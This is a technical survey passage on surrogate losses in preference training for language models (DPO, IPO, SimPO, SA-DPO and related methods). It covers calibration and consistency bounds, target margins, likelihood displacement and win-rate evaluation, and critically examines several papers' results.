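Labelling errors are rarely uniform across pairs, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that raters are more likely to mislabel similar responses than clearly different ones. If most wrong labels fall on close pairs, few of them will be at z = −5 under a good model. In that case, a bounded loss protects against rare errors while still slowing the correction of the model's own worst mistakes.

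## Whether a low surrogate loss guarantees a correct ranking

Lowering a surrogate loss does not guarantee fewer misranked pairs, which is the aim of training. Long before DPO, statisticians settled when it does for an idealised version of ordinary classification, with unlimited data and a model that can give every pair any margin. Under these assumptions, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) relates the rate of mistakes to the value of any non-negative surrogate. Under the same assumptions, minimising a convex loss leads to the correct ranking exactly when the loss is differentiable at zero and slopes downward there.

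### Calibration

Suppose response A beats response B in a share q of verdicts. At a margin z in A's favour, the expected loss is

q · φ(z) + (1 − q) · φ(−z)

A loss is calibrated if, for every q other than one half, the lowest expected loss with the wrong sign of z is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss overall. A model that reaches the minimum on a pair therefore orders that pair correctly. For the logistic loss and q = 0.73, the minimum is 0.58, at z = 1. A model that doesn't put A ahead can get no lower than 0.69, at z = 0, so the wrong order adds at least 0.11 to the expected loss.

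At z = 0, the expected loss has slope (2q − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and A wins more often than not, moving towards the correct order lowers the expected loss, and convexity means it cannot be lower on the other side of zero. The hinge max(0, −z) has a corner at zero, so it has no single slope there and does not meet this condition. Its expected loss is lowest at z = 0 for every q between 0 and 1, so a tie is optimal even if A wins 99% of the time. RePO's target margin restores calibration by moving the corner to the right of zero.

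The least extra loss from a wrong order depends on how often the better response wins:

| Loss | Better response wins 52.5% | Better response wins 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Hinge, corner at 1 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.23 |
| Hinge, corner at 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sigmoid loss is not convex, so the slope rule does not cover it, but it is calibrated all the same.

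Wills and colleagues apply the classical theory to DPO. They compare a model's reward accuracy with the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach, and show that the shortfall is at most

√(2 × excess logistic loss)

where the excess is the distance from the lowest achievable loss. An excess of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points, and a guarantee of one point requires an excess of 0.00005. The bound is nearly exact for close pairs. If every pair has a 52.5% winner and the model narrowly misranks all of them, it loses 5 points of accuracy for an excess of only 0.00125.

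Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves that this square-root relation is universal for smooth convex losses. The table implies better rates for two other losses. The shortfall is at most the excess loss with the hinge at 1, and at most twice the excess loss with the sigmoid loss. In the ideal setting, a bounded loss therefore has a stronger guarantee than DPO's, provided training gets close to the minimum.

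A developer can't tell from a training curve alone how much of the loss is excess, meaning above the lowest achievable value. If 73% of raters prefer the same response in each pair, the lowest achievable loss is 0.58, so a loss of 0.60 is close to perfect. If raters are nearly unanimous, the same loss is poor because the lowest achievable value is close to zero.

### Where language models depart from the ideal

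A low DPO loss guarantees reward accuracy but not ranking accuracy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as a smooth margin loss on the raw margin m, with the reference model's raw margin as the target. That target is negative when the reference favours the rejected response. Suppose training raises the model's margin from the reference value of −30 to −5. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 2.5 and the loss is only 0.08, but the model is still 148 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

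Because DPO gives each response a single score, minimising its loss can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The majority preferences all fit the order A, B, C. If the dataset contains the three comparisons equally often, the logistic loss is lowest when each response's predicted total wins match its actual total. In one round of the three comparisons, B averages 1.44 wins and A averages 1.15, so the best-fitting scores put B first. Mohri and Zhong cite a related finding by Gölz and colleagues that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their total support.

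Wills and colleagues sum the log-odds around each triangle of responses. They show that, with a flexible enough model, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most 1/24 of the average square of this sum. This bound can be loose, as the earlier example with preferences of 73%, 73% and 80% shows. If the three responses are equally common, the bound allows a shortfall of 8 points, but the best-fitting scores rank all three correctly.

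The guarantee can also fail when the model class is too small. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) notes that the classical guarantee still holds if the class contains the best possible predictor. Otherwise, minimising a calibrated loss can produce more mistakes than necessary. In the one-parameter example with four pairs, the logistic loss is lowest for a model that gets three pairs wrong, although another model in the class gets only one wrong. Zhong therefore argues that the classical guarantee is not relevant to restricted classes, and develops bounds that compare a model with the best one in its own class.

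### A pair that every model scores almost equally

Mohri and Zhong look for such a bound for preference training. It would ensure that a model with nearly the lowest surrogate loss in its class also has nearly the fewest mistakes in its class, whatever the data. They prove that no useful bound of this kind exists under three assumptions:

- However small a number ε one picks, some pair has scores that differ by less than ε under every model in the class. They call this equicontinuity and have near-synonymous responses in mind.
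- For any single pair, some model in the class ranks it correctly.
- The class contains a model that gives every response the same score. In DPO, the untrained copy of the reference model does this.

The proof uses a dataset with only one pair, on which every verdict is the same. The pair's scaled margin stays below ε = 0.01 under every model. The untrained copy has a logistic loss of 0.6931, and no model in the class gets below 0.6882, so the copy is within 0.005 of the best. But it scores the pair as a tie, which counts as a mistake if the losing response comes first in the record. Its error is then 100%, while the best model's is zero. Choosing pairs with ever smaller ε shrinks the excess loss towards zero and leaves the error at 100%. A bound that covers all datasets must therefore allow 100% error even when the excess loss is negligible.

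The result does not depend on how ties are treated, because under the second assumption the class also contains a model that strictly prefers the losing response and has a loss within 0.01 of the best.

"Low" in this argument means low relative to the rest of the class. The loss in the example is 0.69, the same as before training. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that minimising the surrogate to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is wrong for the logistic loss, because a misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of pairs are misranked. But preference training rarely reaches a loss that low. An average of 0.5 allows up to 72% of pairs to be misranked, and when raters disagree the loss cannot approach zero.

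The first two assumptions contradict each other for a language model, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length allow only finitely many pairs. One of those pairs would have to be closer than every ε, which makes it an exact tie under every model, so no model could rank it correctly. Any guarantee that has to cover every dataset still gets weaker as the closest pair gets closer. But the worst case also needs a dataset made up mostly of very close pairs. If they make up 2% of the data, they can account for at most two percentage points of hidden ranking error, and ranking two near-synonyms in the wrong order does little harm.

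Mohri and Zhong themselves recover consistency for finite data, assuming that the verdicts never conflict, that some model in the class ranks every pair correctly, and that multiplying a model's scores by any positive number gives another model in the class. Scaling up the correct model's scores then drives every margin to infinity and the logistic loss to zero. For a dataset of 61,000 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, an average loss below 0.000011 means that every pair is ranked correctly. The result covers only the pairs in the dataset.

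Free scaling is also incompatible with equicontinuity, because enough scaling makes any nonzero difference large. The paper treats equicontinuity as natural for language models but later describes their scores as unbounded. Which description fits better depends on the training run. A few passes at a small learning rate keep margins small, so the negative result is more relevant to short runs than to a model trained until it fits all its training data.

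### Adding a target margin

The problem would disappear if every model in the class had to separate every pair by at least γ. Mohri and Zhong show that, for DPO's loss on a score difference, the extra mistakes would then be at most the excess loss divided by βγ, apart from corrections for conflicts between pairs. They explain that a neural network cannot meet this condition because its scores vary continuously with its input. If its preference changes between two prompts, the score difference must pass through zero somewhere between them. Decision trees and models with rounded outputs can meet the condition because their scores can change abruptly.

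Their practical remedy is to put the margin in the loss, replacing φ(z) with φ(z − γ). A misranked pair has z ≤ 0, so its loss is at least φ(−γ). It follows that

share of misranked pairs ≤ average shifted loss / φ(−γ)

The factor 1/φ(−γ) is the smallest that works in general. With the logistic loss, the factor falls from 1.44 at γ = 0 to 0.76 at γ = 1, but the shifted loss rises. For the exponential loss, the two changes cancel exactly because shifting the margin only multiplies exp(−z) by a constant.

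The paper's argument does not show that the margin is necessary for a guarantee, although the paper presents it that way. The inequality also holds at γ = 0, where it is the usual upper bound from a convex curve that lies above the step function. The margin also does not guarantee a correct ranking for the pair that no model can separate. The shifted loss on that pair lies between φ(ε − γ) and φ(−ε − γ) for every model, so a model that misranks it is still almost optimal. The full theorem has an extra term for margins that the model class cannot reach. That term is close to 1 for this pair, so the bound permits 100% error.

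#### The price of an unreachable target

Suppose the model's scaled margins cannot exceed K. Even a model that gives every pair the correct order and the largest possible lead then has a shifted loss of φ(K − γ), and the bound cannot fall below

φ(K − γ) / φ(−γ)

Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile and use it to rank losses. For K = 5, it takes these values:

| Loss | γ = 0 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
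|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − z)² | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − z)³ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Exponential | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At γ = 10, the steeper hinges have a clear advantage over the logistic loss, and the sigmoid loss has almost no guarantee left. The paper concludes that losses with heavier tails, which rise faster for bad mistakes, are strictly better for models with limited capacity.

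All the numbers in the table describe the same error-free model. The logistic bound allows it to misrank 50% of pairs and the cubic bound 16%, so the profile compares how loose the bounds are, not how many errors the losses cause. The allowed error rate also rises with γ for every loss except the exponential. According to the paper's text, the rate for the hinge losses decays to zero for large margins, but the paper's formula for it, (1 − K/(1 + γ))ᵏ for degree k, tends to 1.

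A modest target margin can still tighten the bound. If training ends with an excess loss of 0.05 regardless of the target, the logistic bound for K = 5 falls from 8.2% without a margin to 4.6% at γ = 1.8, then rises to 51% at γ = 10. In practice, a larger target would probably change the excess loss too.

Mohri and Zhong tested the ranking of losses on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with a target margin of 1. They restricted the model's capacity by training it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones. After 550 steps, accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's loss, 94.5% with IPO's and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. These figures probably measure accuracy on the training pairs, because if even a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, no model could match 99.7% of the labels on new pairs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that steep losses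 fit the recorded labels faster, but it doesn't show whether they rank responses better.

### SA-DPO: smaller targets for similar responses

A fixed target asks for the same lead whether two responses differ completely or by one synonym. Structure-aware DPO, or SA-DPO, makes the target proportional to the distance d between the responses:

−log σ(βρ − c · d)

Mohri and Zhong measure d by converting each response into a vector with an embedding model and comparing the directions of the two vectors. They set c to about 3.4, which gives an average target of 0.7, matching the fixed target that worked best for SimPO in their tests. For code, they also suggest edit distance, the fewest changes needed to turn one text into the other. But similar wording does not imply similar quality. One wrong character can break a program, and SA-DPO with edit distance would require almost no lead for the working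 version over the broken one.

Their theorem for varying targets covers a different loss from the one they train. It divides each pair's loss by φ(−c · d), and SA-DPO leaves this division out. The omission reverses the order of the weights at z = 0:

| Distance d | SA-DPO weight | Weight with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

SA-DPO gives dissimilar pairs the most weight at the start. The loss with the guarantee gives it to near-identical ones.

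The main test trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and another used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller collection from the company Argilla. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the distinct and ambiguous groups are the halves of the test set with larger and smaller distances:

| Ranking accuracy (%) | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
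|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

The gains over both baselines are consistent and mostly exceed the variation between runs. Relaxed targets cannot explain the 11-point lead over DPO on the most ambiguous pairs, because DPO has no target margin and so is already less demanding on similar pairs than SA-DPO. SimPO also beats DPO on these pairs, despite using a full-sized target. The lead in the ambiguous half comes entirely from these pairs. The averages imply that DPO was ahead on the rest of that half, by about half a point if the most ambiguous "fifth" is a fifth of that half and by 4 points if it is a fifth of the whole test set.

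On the Qwen model, Mohri and Zhong also counted how often the learned margin exceeded the target. It did so 58.0% of the time for DPO, 63.0% for SimPO and 72.3% for SA-DPO, though they had to choose a stand-in target for DPO. They read this as evidence that SA-DPO keeps its targets within the model's capacity. If each method was measured against its own target, part of the increase reflects lower targets for similar pairs.

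PairRM, a model that compares two answers side by side, ranked SA-DPO's generated answers above DPO's on 58.5% of 200 conversational prompts. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. A similar comparison with SimPO would have tested the benefit of varying the target, as opposed to just having one, but none was made.

A further experiment on 100 pairs of near-identical responses contradicts the intended mechanism. DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7, and SA-DPO with a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.3. SA-DPO therefore separated the responses far more strongly than DPO, although the paper presents its lower loss as a sign that it stops learning spurious differences between synonyms. The reported loss and margin imply a target of about 0.5. In a simple model where the responses' gradients stay fixed, such a target raises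 the final margin by at most 0.5 over the same number of steps, so some other difference between the runs must explain most of the gap.

### From the right order to the right model

Even a perfect ranking does not determine the best model under a KL penalty, because the optimum depends on the size of the differences between rewards. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (December 2025), Nathan Kallus studies how much can be learned about those differences without assuming Bradley–Terry. He assumes only that the probability of one response being preferred to another is an unknown increasing function of the difference in their rewards.

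One of the methods compares pairs with other pairs. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the relative margins on two recorded comparisons, its loss is

log(1 + exp(−(ρ₁ + ρ₂)))

Swapping the responses in the second pair puts its loser first and changes its lead from ρ₂ to −ρ₂. The model should then rank the first lead above the second, which requires ρ₁ > −ρ₂. DPO compares each lead only with zero, whereas comparing leads with each other also shows their relative sizes.

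If the excess pairs-of-pairs loss is ε, the excess ranking error is at most of order √ε. The ranking error grows with the square of the distance between the learned and true rewards, after allowing for scale, so this distance can be as large as order ε^(1/4). The distance controls how far the resulting model is from the optimal one, so halving the bound on the model's error requires cutting the excess loss by a factor of 16. Kallus describes this bound as a conservative worst case, which improves when few comparisons are close. It does not apply to ordinary DPO.

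In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible responses per prompt, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. Under the curve furthest from logistic, a response that was better by 0.5 won only 51% of the time, and one that was better by 2 won 94%. DPO's average reward fell as the true curve moved towards this shape. The pairs-of-pairs method still relies on the logistic loss, and its average reward also fell, though somewhat less at first. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout. DPO showed a similar pattern with a small Qwen3 model, but there were only four replications and the results were quite noisy.

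### Non-convex losses in the proper-loss account

Calibration requires only the right order. A stricter requirement is that the model's predicted probabilities are correct, which calls for a proper loss, one whose average is minimised by reporting the true probability. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds DPO from the theory of proper losses and a general model of human choice in which people may also decline to choose. Its main theorem shows that for any surrogate φ that strictly decreases with the margin, convex or not, and any strictly increasing curve from margins to probabilities, there is a proper loss that connects the two.

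The theorem covers the sigmoid and Savage losses, and a further result covers losses with a target margin. That result leaves out IPO's squared loss, which is calibrated but rises again past its target.

The theorem does not show that training with such a surrogate recovers the probabilities. A proper loss has one part for each verdict, and the theorem matches the surrogate to only one of them. If c is the model's predicted probability that A wins, the sigmoid loss is c when B wins. Under the logistic curve, the matching part for when A wins is c − log c, up to a constant. Preference training instead applies the same surrogate to both verdicts, which makes the loss 1 − c when A wins. The resulting loss is not proper, so it pushes margins outward without limit instead of stopping at the true reward gap.

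Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of a non-convex loss that equals exp(−z) for most margins but levels off at a maximum value, a, for very negative ones. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with this loss and compared it on AlpacaEval 2 with one trained on the plain exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained with the capped loss won 53.0% of comparisons at a = 3, 54.5% at a = 6 and 44.6% at a = 10. The loss with the highest cap is the most similar to the exponential loss, so its win rate should have been closest to 50%, but it was the furthest away. Differences between training runs may therefore explain much of the result.

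### Why one theory favours steep losses and another bounded ones

Mohri and Zhong prefer losses that rise steeply for bad mistakes, whereas the theory of label noise supports losses that level off. The two recommendations rest on different assumptions about why a pair falls far below its target. In the margin-capacity comparison, some model can rank every pair as labelled and only the size of its scores is limited, so a large negative margin is a model error that warrants a strong correction. The noise theorem applies when some labels are wrong at random, and it places no limit on the scores. A large negative margin on a good model then often means a bad label.

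With a target margin of 1, the cubic hinge gives a pair at z = −3 25 times the weight of a pair at z = 1. The logistic loss gives it about twice the weight, and the sigmoid loss gives it about 7% of the weight. The cubic hinge therefore corrects the first pair's ranking fastest if its label is right, but does the most damage to the parameters shared between pairs if the label is wrong.

The poor guarantee for bounded losses also depends on the large target. In the classical setting, which has no target, the sigmoid loss has a better guarantee than the logistic loss. The sigmoid bound weakens at γ = 10 because φ(−γ) stops growing while the model's shifted loss approaches the same upper limit.

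The two remedies do not combine well, because adding a target margin to the sigmoid loss removes the symmetry that makes it robust to random label flips. At γ = 1, the loss values at z and −z no longer have a constant sum. They sum to 1.46 when z = 0 and to nearly 1 when z is large, so flipped labels can change which model is best.

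## What training does to rankings and response probabilities

The guarantees for a low surrogate loss apply to a model that has nearly minimised it, but preference training usually stops well before that. Measurements on real models suggest that DPO leaves most of the reference model's raw rankings unchanged and often makes both responses in a pair less likely.

### The 2024 measurements of ranking accuracy

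Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on open models of the time, using the raw margin m. Two of the models, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, exist in versions before and after DPO:

| Ranking accuracy (%) | Helpful and Harmless | SHP | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, before DPO | 46.2 | 23.5 | 41.5 |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 46.5 | 23.4 | 42.1 |
| Tulu 2, before DPO | 46.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 |
| Tulu 2, after DPO | 46.1 | 23.4 | 42.1 |

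The scores are below 50% partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability. DPO didn't detectably change any of the scores. But the developers may have trained on other data, so the table doesn't show how DPO affects the pairs used in training.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily. But in the Pythia run they present in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss reached its lowest point. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

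They also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share q of raters prefer the chosen response, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, with the raw margin

m* = m_ref + (1/β) log(q/(1 − q))

where m_ref is the raw margin under the reference model. On AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair, this gave Zephyr and Tulu 2 a ceiling of 99% for the middle value of β, against an actual 42%.

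That ceiling looks too high. The calculation treats a unanimous verdict from four raters as 99.9% certainty, although four raters would all choose the same response about half the time if each had only an 84% chance of preferring it. The reported ceiling also stays at 90% or more for every β up to 10, where even a unanimous verdict shifts the margin by only 0.7. For a shift that small to lift accuracy from 42% to 90%, nearly half of all pairs would need a reference margin between −0.7 and 0, which is implausible for whole responses. The small number of corrected pairs in the training runs is better evidence than the size of this gap.

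### A target that depends on the reference model

Because DPO's loss depends on the relative margin ρ, a pair can reach a low loss and still be misranked. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c, so that m_ref = −c, training has to raise ρ to c before the raw order is right. Chen and colleagues prove that a pair is correctly ranked exactly when its loss is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this gives:

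| Reference model's lead for the rejected response, c | Loss at which the order flips | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair with c = 50 has lost almost 99% of its initial weight by the time its order flips. IPO has a stricter limit because its target is a fixed lead over the reference model. With a target of 5, a pair that the reference model misranks by more than 5 is still misranked when its loss is zero.

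Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, makes the same point with a hinge loss. Cho, who also worked on the 2024 study, gives the reference term its own multiplier, κ:

max(0, κ · m_ref − β · m)

The loss reaches zero once m exceeds a target of (κ/β) · m_ref. This target is negative for pairs that the reference model misranks. With κ = 0, the target is zero for every pair, and training continues on each pair until the model ranks it correctly. With a very large κ, training acts almost entirely on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. The target also depends on how sharp the reference model is. Squaring the reference model's probabilities and renormalising would double every target without changing any ranking.

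DPO has κ = β and a smooth loss that gives every pair the same weight at the start of training. The reference model's mistakes matter only later, as that weight fades. Cho concludes that DPO learns mainly from pairs the reference model gets right, and that a model starting as a copy of its reference has a loss close to zero and little to learn, but this is true only of the hinge version.

Other pairs can also prevent a correction. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has only one parameter and starts with equal probabilities. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the best response's probability to 48%. With 50 comparisons of the first response against the third and five of each of the other two pairs, DPO lowers that probability to 21%, and the average reward drops from 1 to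 about 0.9. This happens because the most frequent comparison outweighs the others, not because the reference model makes a mistake.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, from May 2026, turns the reference model's offset into a condition:

m_ref > −Δ*/β

If the reward gap is large enough to overcome any preference the reference model has for the rejected response, the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response the higher probability. Otherwise, it favours the rejected response. The paper argues that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if every pair meets this condition, because DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. DPO therefore pushes the margin towards infinity, while the margin at the RLHF optimum may be negative.

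The condition determines whether the optimum that DPO and RLHF share ranks the two responses correctly. It does not determine whether the methods are equivalent, which depends on the verdicts in the dataset. If the dataset contains verdicts in both directions in Bradley–Terry proportions, DPO's loss has its minimum at ρ = Δ*/β, which is the RLHF optimum whatever the sign of m*. If every verdict favours the same response, DPO's margin grows without limit, even when the reference model ranks the pair correctly.

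The paper also reports a more recent measurement, in which 45.5% of the pairs in a widely used dataset violated the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with β = 0.1. The reference margins had a standard deviation of 47, so offsets of 30 or 50 are common. However, the average value of Δ*/β was only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that small would split raters 50.5 to 49.5, so these gaps are probably reward-model scores on a much smaller scale. If the reference margins are roughly normal, a true gap of 1 on every pair would still leave about 37% of pairs violating the condition, and a gap of 3 would leave about 23%.

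To fix this, the paper adds a target margin that is larger when the reference model gives both responses low probability. The published formula uses the reciprocals of whole-response probabilities. As written, it would make the target so large that every pair kept its full weight throughout training, so the experiments may have used a rescaled version. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the method had a length-controlled win rate of 34.0% on AlpacaEval 2. A simpler fix, which replaces negative reference margins with zero in DPO's loss, scored 23.9%, so removing the negative targets is not enough to explain the method's result.

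In another test, the researchers first worsened the reference model by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and the new method between 24.3% and 27.6%. The new method's scores were 6 to 10 points below its result with the original reference model, although the researchers call it robust.

### How a margin can grow while both responses become less likely

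A model can rank two responses correctly whether it gives them high or low probabilities. Training can raise the margin by 5 by raising the chosen response's log-probability by 5, or by lowering the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 15. DPO's loss is the same in both cases. In the second case, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which no rater has compared. Researchers call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

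*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the derivation of DPO. RLHF penalises departures from the reference model on every possible response, but the paper shows that penalising only departures on responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. Under this narrower penalty, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every response in the dataset has at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability after optimisation. The same loss therefore corresponds to both the intended optimisation problem and one whose solution makes the chosen response less likely, although this does not prove that DPO always reaches that solution.

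Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces each log-ratio a = log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with a · exp(−a). This changes little near the reference model but has a large effect once a response has lost probability. If the chosen response keeps its reference log-probability and the rejected one's falls by 3, the logistic factor in the gradient at β = 0.1 is still 0.43 under DPO but only 0.002 under SquaredPO. Training on the pair has then practically stopped, which limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall afterwards. In experiments with Llama 3 8B, Pipano and colleagues found that SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO and performed competitively.

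### Separate weights for the two responses

The gradient weight w(z) cannot prevent displacement, because it multiplies the updates for both responses by the same number. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, therefore give each response its own weight. Let s_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and s_l that of the rejected one. A gradient-descent step on any loss that depends on these two log-probabilities moves the parameters along

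d_w · s_w − d_l · s_l

where d_w measures how strongly the loss pushes the chosen response up and d_l how strongly it pushes the rejected one down. For very small steps, the log-probabilities then change at these rates:

- chosen: d_w · ‖s_w‖² − d_l · ⟨s_w, s_l⟩
- rejected: d_w · ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l · ‖s_l‖²

The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. It is usually positive because both responses answer the same prompt and often share much of their wording. When it is positive, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one, an effect known as gradient entanglement.

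The weights differ between methods:

| Loss | d_w | d_l |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βρ) | βσ(−βρ) |
| SLiC-HF | 1 + λ while m < γ, then λ | 1 while m < γ, then 0 |
| RRHF | 1 + λ while m < 0, then λ | 1 while m < 0, then 0 |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−a_w) | σ(a_l) |

The constant λ comes from the extra training on a good response in SLiC-HF and RRHF. The table leaves out RRHF's division by length. DIL-BCE, a loss based on imitation learning, treats the responses separately. Its weights depend on a_w and a_l, the changes in each response's log-probability since the start of training.

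Take a pair with ‖s_w‖ = 3, ‖s_l‖ = 5 and a cosine of 0.8 between the gradients, so that ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ = 12. With λ = 0.5 and without DPO's common factor β, the rates are:

| Loss | d_w | d_l | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −6.5 | +5.0 |
| SLiC-HF or RRHF, below the threshold | 1.5 | 1 | +1.5 | −7.0 | +8.5 |
| SLiC-HF or RRHF, above the threshold | 0.5 | 0 | +4.5 | +6.0 | −1.5 |
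| DIL-BCE, at a_w = −0.02 and a_l = −0.8 | 0.505 | 0.31 | +0.8 | −1.7 | +2.5 |

In this example, DPO widens the margin but makes both responses less likely. Another surrogate on the same margin would multiply the changes of −1.5 for the chosen response and −6.5 for the rejected one by the same positive weight, so the chosen response would still become less likely. SLiC-HF and RRHF protect the chosen response while the pair is below the threshold. Above it, the hinge term is zero and only the likelihood term, which has constant weight, remains. Here that term raises the log-probability of the rejected response faster than that of the chosen one, so the margin shrinks until the pair falls below the threshold and the hinge term becomes active again.

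DIL-BCE starts with equal weights on the chosen and rejected responses, so at first it lowers the chosen response just as DPO does. As the rejected response falls, its weight shrinks. With the gradients held fixed, the chosen response starts to recover once the rejected one has fallen by about 0.45. By then, the chosen response has fallen by less than 0.1.

The chosen response does not fall, and the rejected one does not rise, if

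cosine × ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/cosine) × ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the example it runs from 1.33 to 2.08, so DPO's ratio of 1 falls below it. If the two gradients had the same length, the band would include 1 however similar their directions. For an isolated pair, displacement under DPO therefore requires the rejected response's gradient to be larger than the chosen response's and to point in a similar direction. Training can make the rejected response's gradient larger, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores grows as the token becomes less likely. The condition leaves out the updates for other pairs in a real batch, which also change the probabilities of both responses.

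### What reweighting achieved

Several remedies directly discourage the chosen response's probability from falling. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes two: adding ordinary likelihood training on the chosen response, and adding a penalty when its probability falls below the reference model's. The paper finds that the penalty does not remove DPO's underlying limitations.

Chen, Wu and colleagues instead adjust the two weights during training, using a method called reward calibration. It estimates the lengths of the two gradients and sets d_w/d_l to ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, DPO's weights become 0.65 and 0.39. The chosen response's log-probability then rises at a rate of 1.2 and the rejected response's falls at 1.9, so the margin grows at 3.1, compared with 5.0 under plain DPO.

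The clearest benefit came with Pythia 2.8B. On AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, answers from the calibrated DPO model beat those from the ordinary DPO model 70.6% of the time. For DIL-BCE, which already treats the responses separately, the win rate was 51.4%, within sampling error of no effect. Pythia's learning rate was at least 200 times that of the two 7-billion-parameter models, so its probabilities may have drifted further and needed more correction.

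On Qwen 2.5 7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 44.8% to 45.3%. The changes for six other losses ranged from −0.05 to +1.33 points.

The largest reported gain from calibrating DPO, from 24.3% to 36.4% on Mistral 7B, is doubtful. Three of the six scores for uncalibrated DPO match those of another method's failed run to two decimal places. That run scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks, while the DPO model scored a normal 37.6% on GSM8K, so the published row may mix results from two models. On the other three benchmarks, calibration changed DPO's scores by less than a point.

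### Win rate instead of fixed pairs

Ranking accuracy and response probabilities are both measured on a fixed set of texts, most of which the trained model would never write. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath, who both helped write the 2024 study, argue that preference training should be judged by win rate, the probability that a rater prefers the model's own response to an opponent's.

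Their argument rests on two requirements. When there is only one prompt and each side can give only one response, a model's score must increase with the probability that raters prefer its response. Otherwise, each comparison must count in proportion to how often the prompt and the two responses occur. They prove that the only scores that meet both requirements have the form

average of h(P(y beats y′))

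where y comes from the model, y′ comes from the opponent, and h is any increasing function. Ordinary win rate is the case h(p) = p. Ranking accuracy fails the second requirement because a pair counts fully even if the model almost never writes either response. DPO's loss has the same problem: a model can improve it on the recorded pairs while shifting probability to bad responses that the dataset does not contain.

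The Pythia runs from 2024 fit this argument. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far enough from its reference model, win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. A developer who chose the final model by loss or ranking accuracy would have trained for too long.

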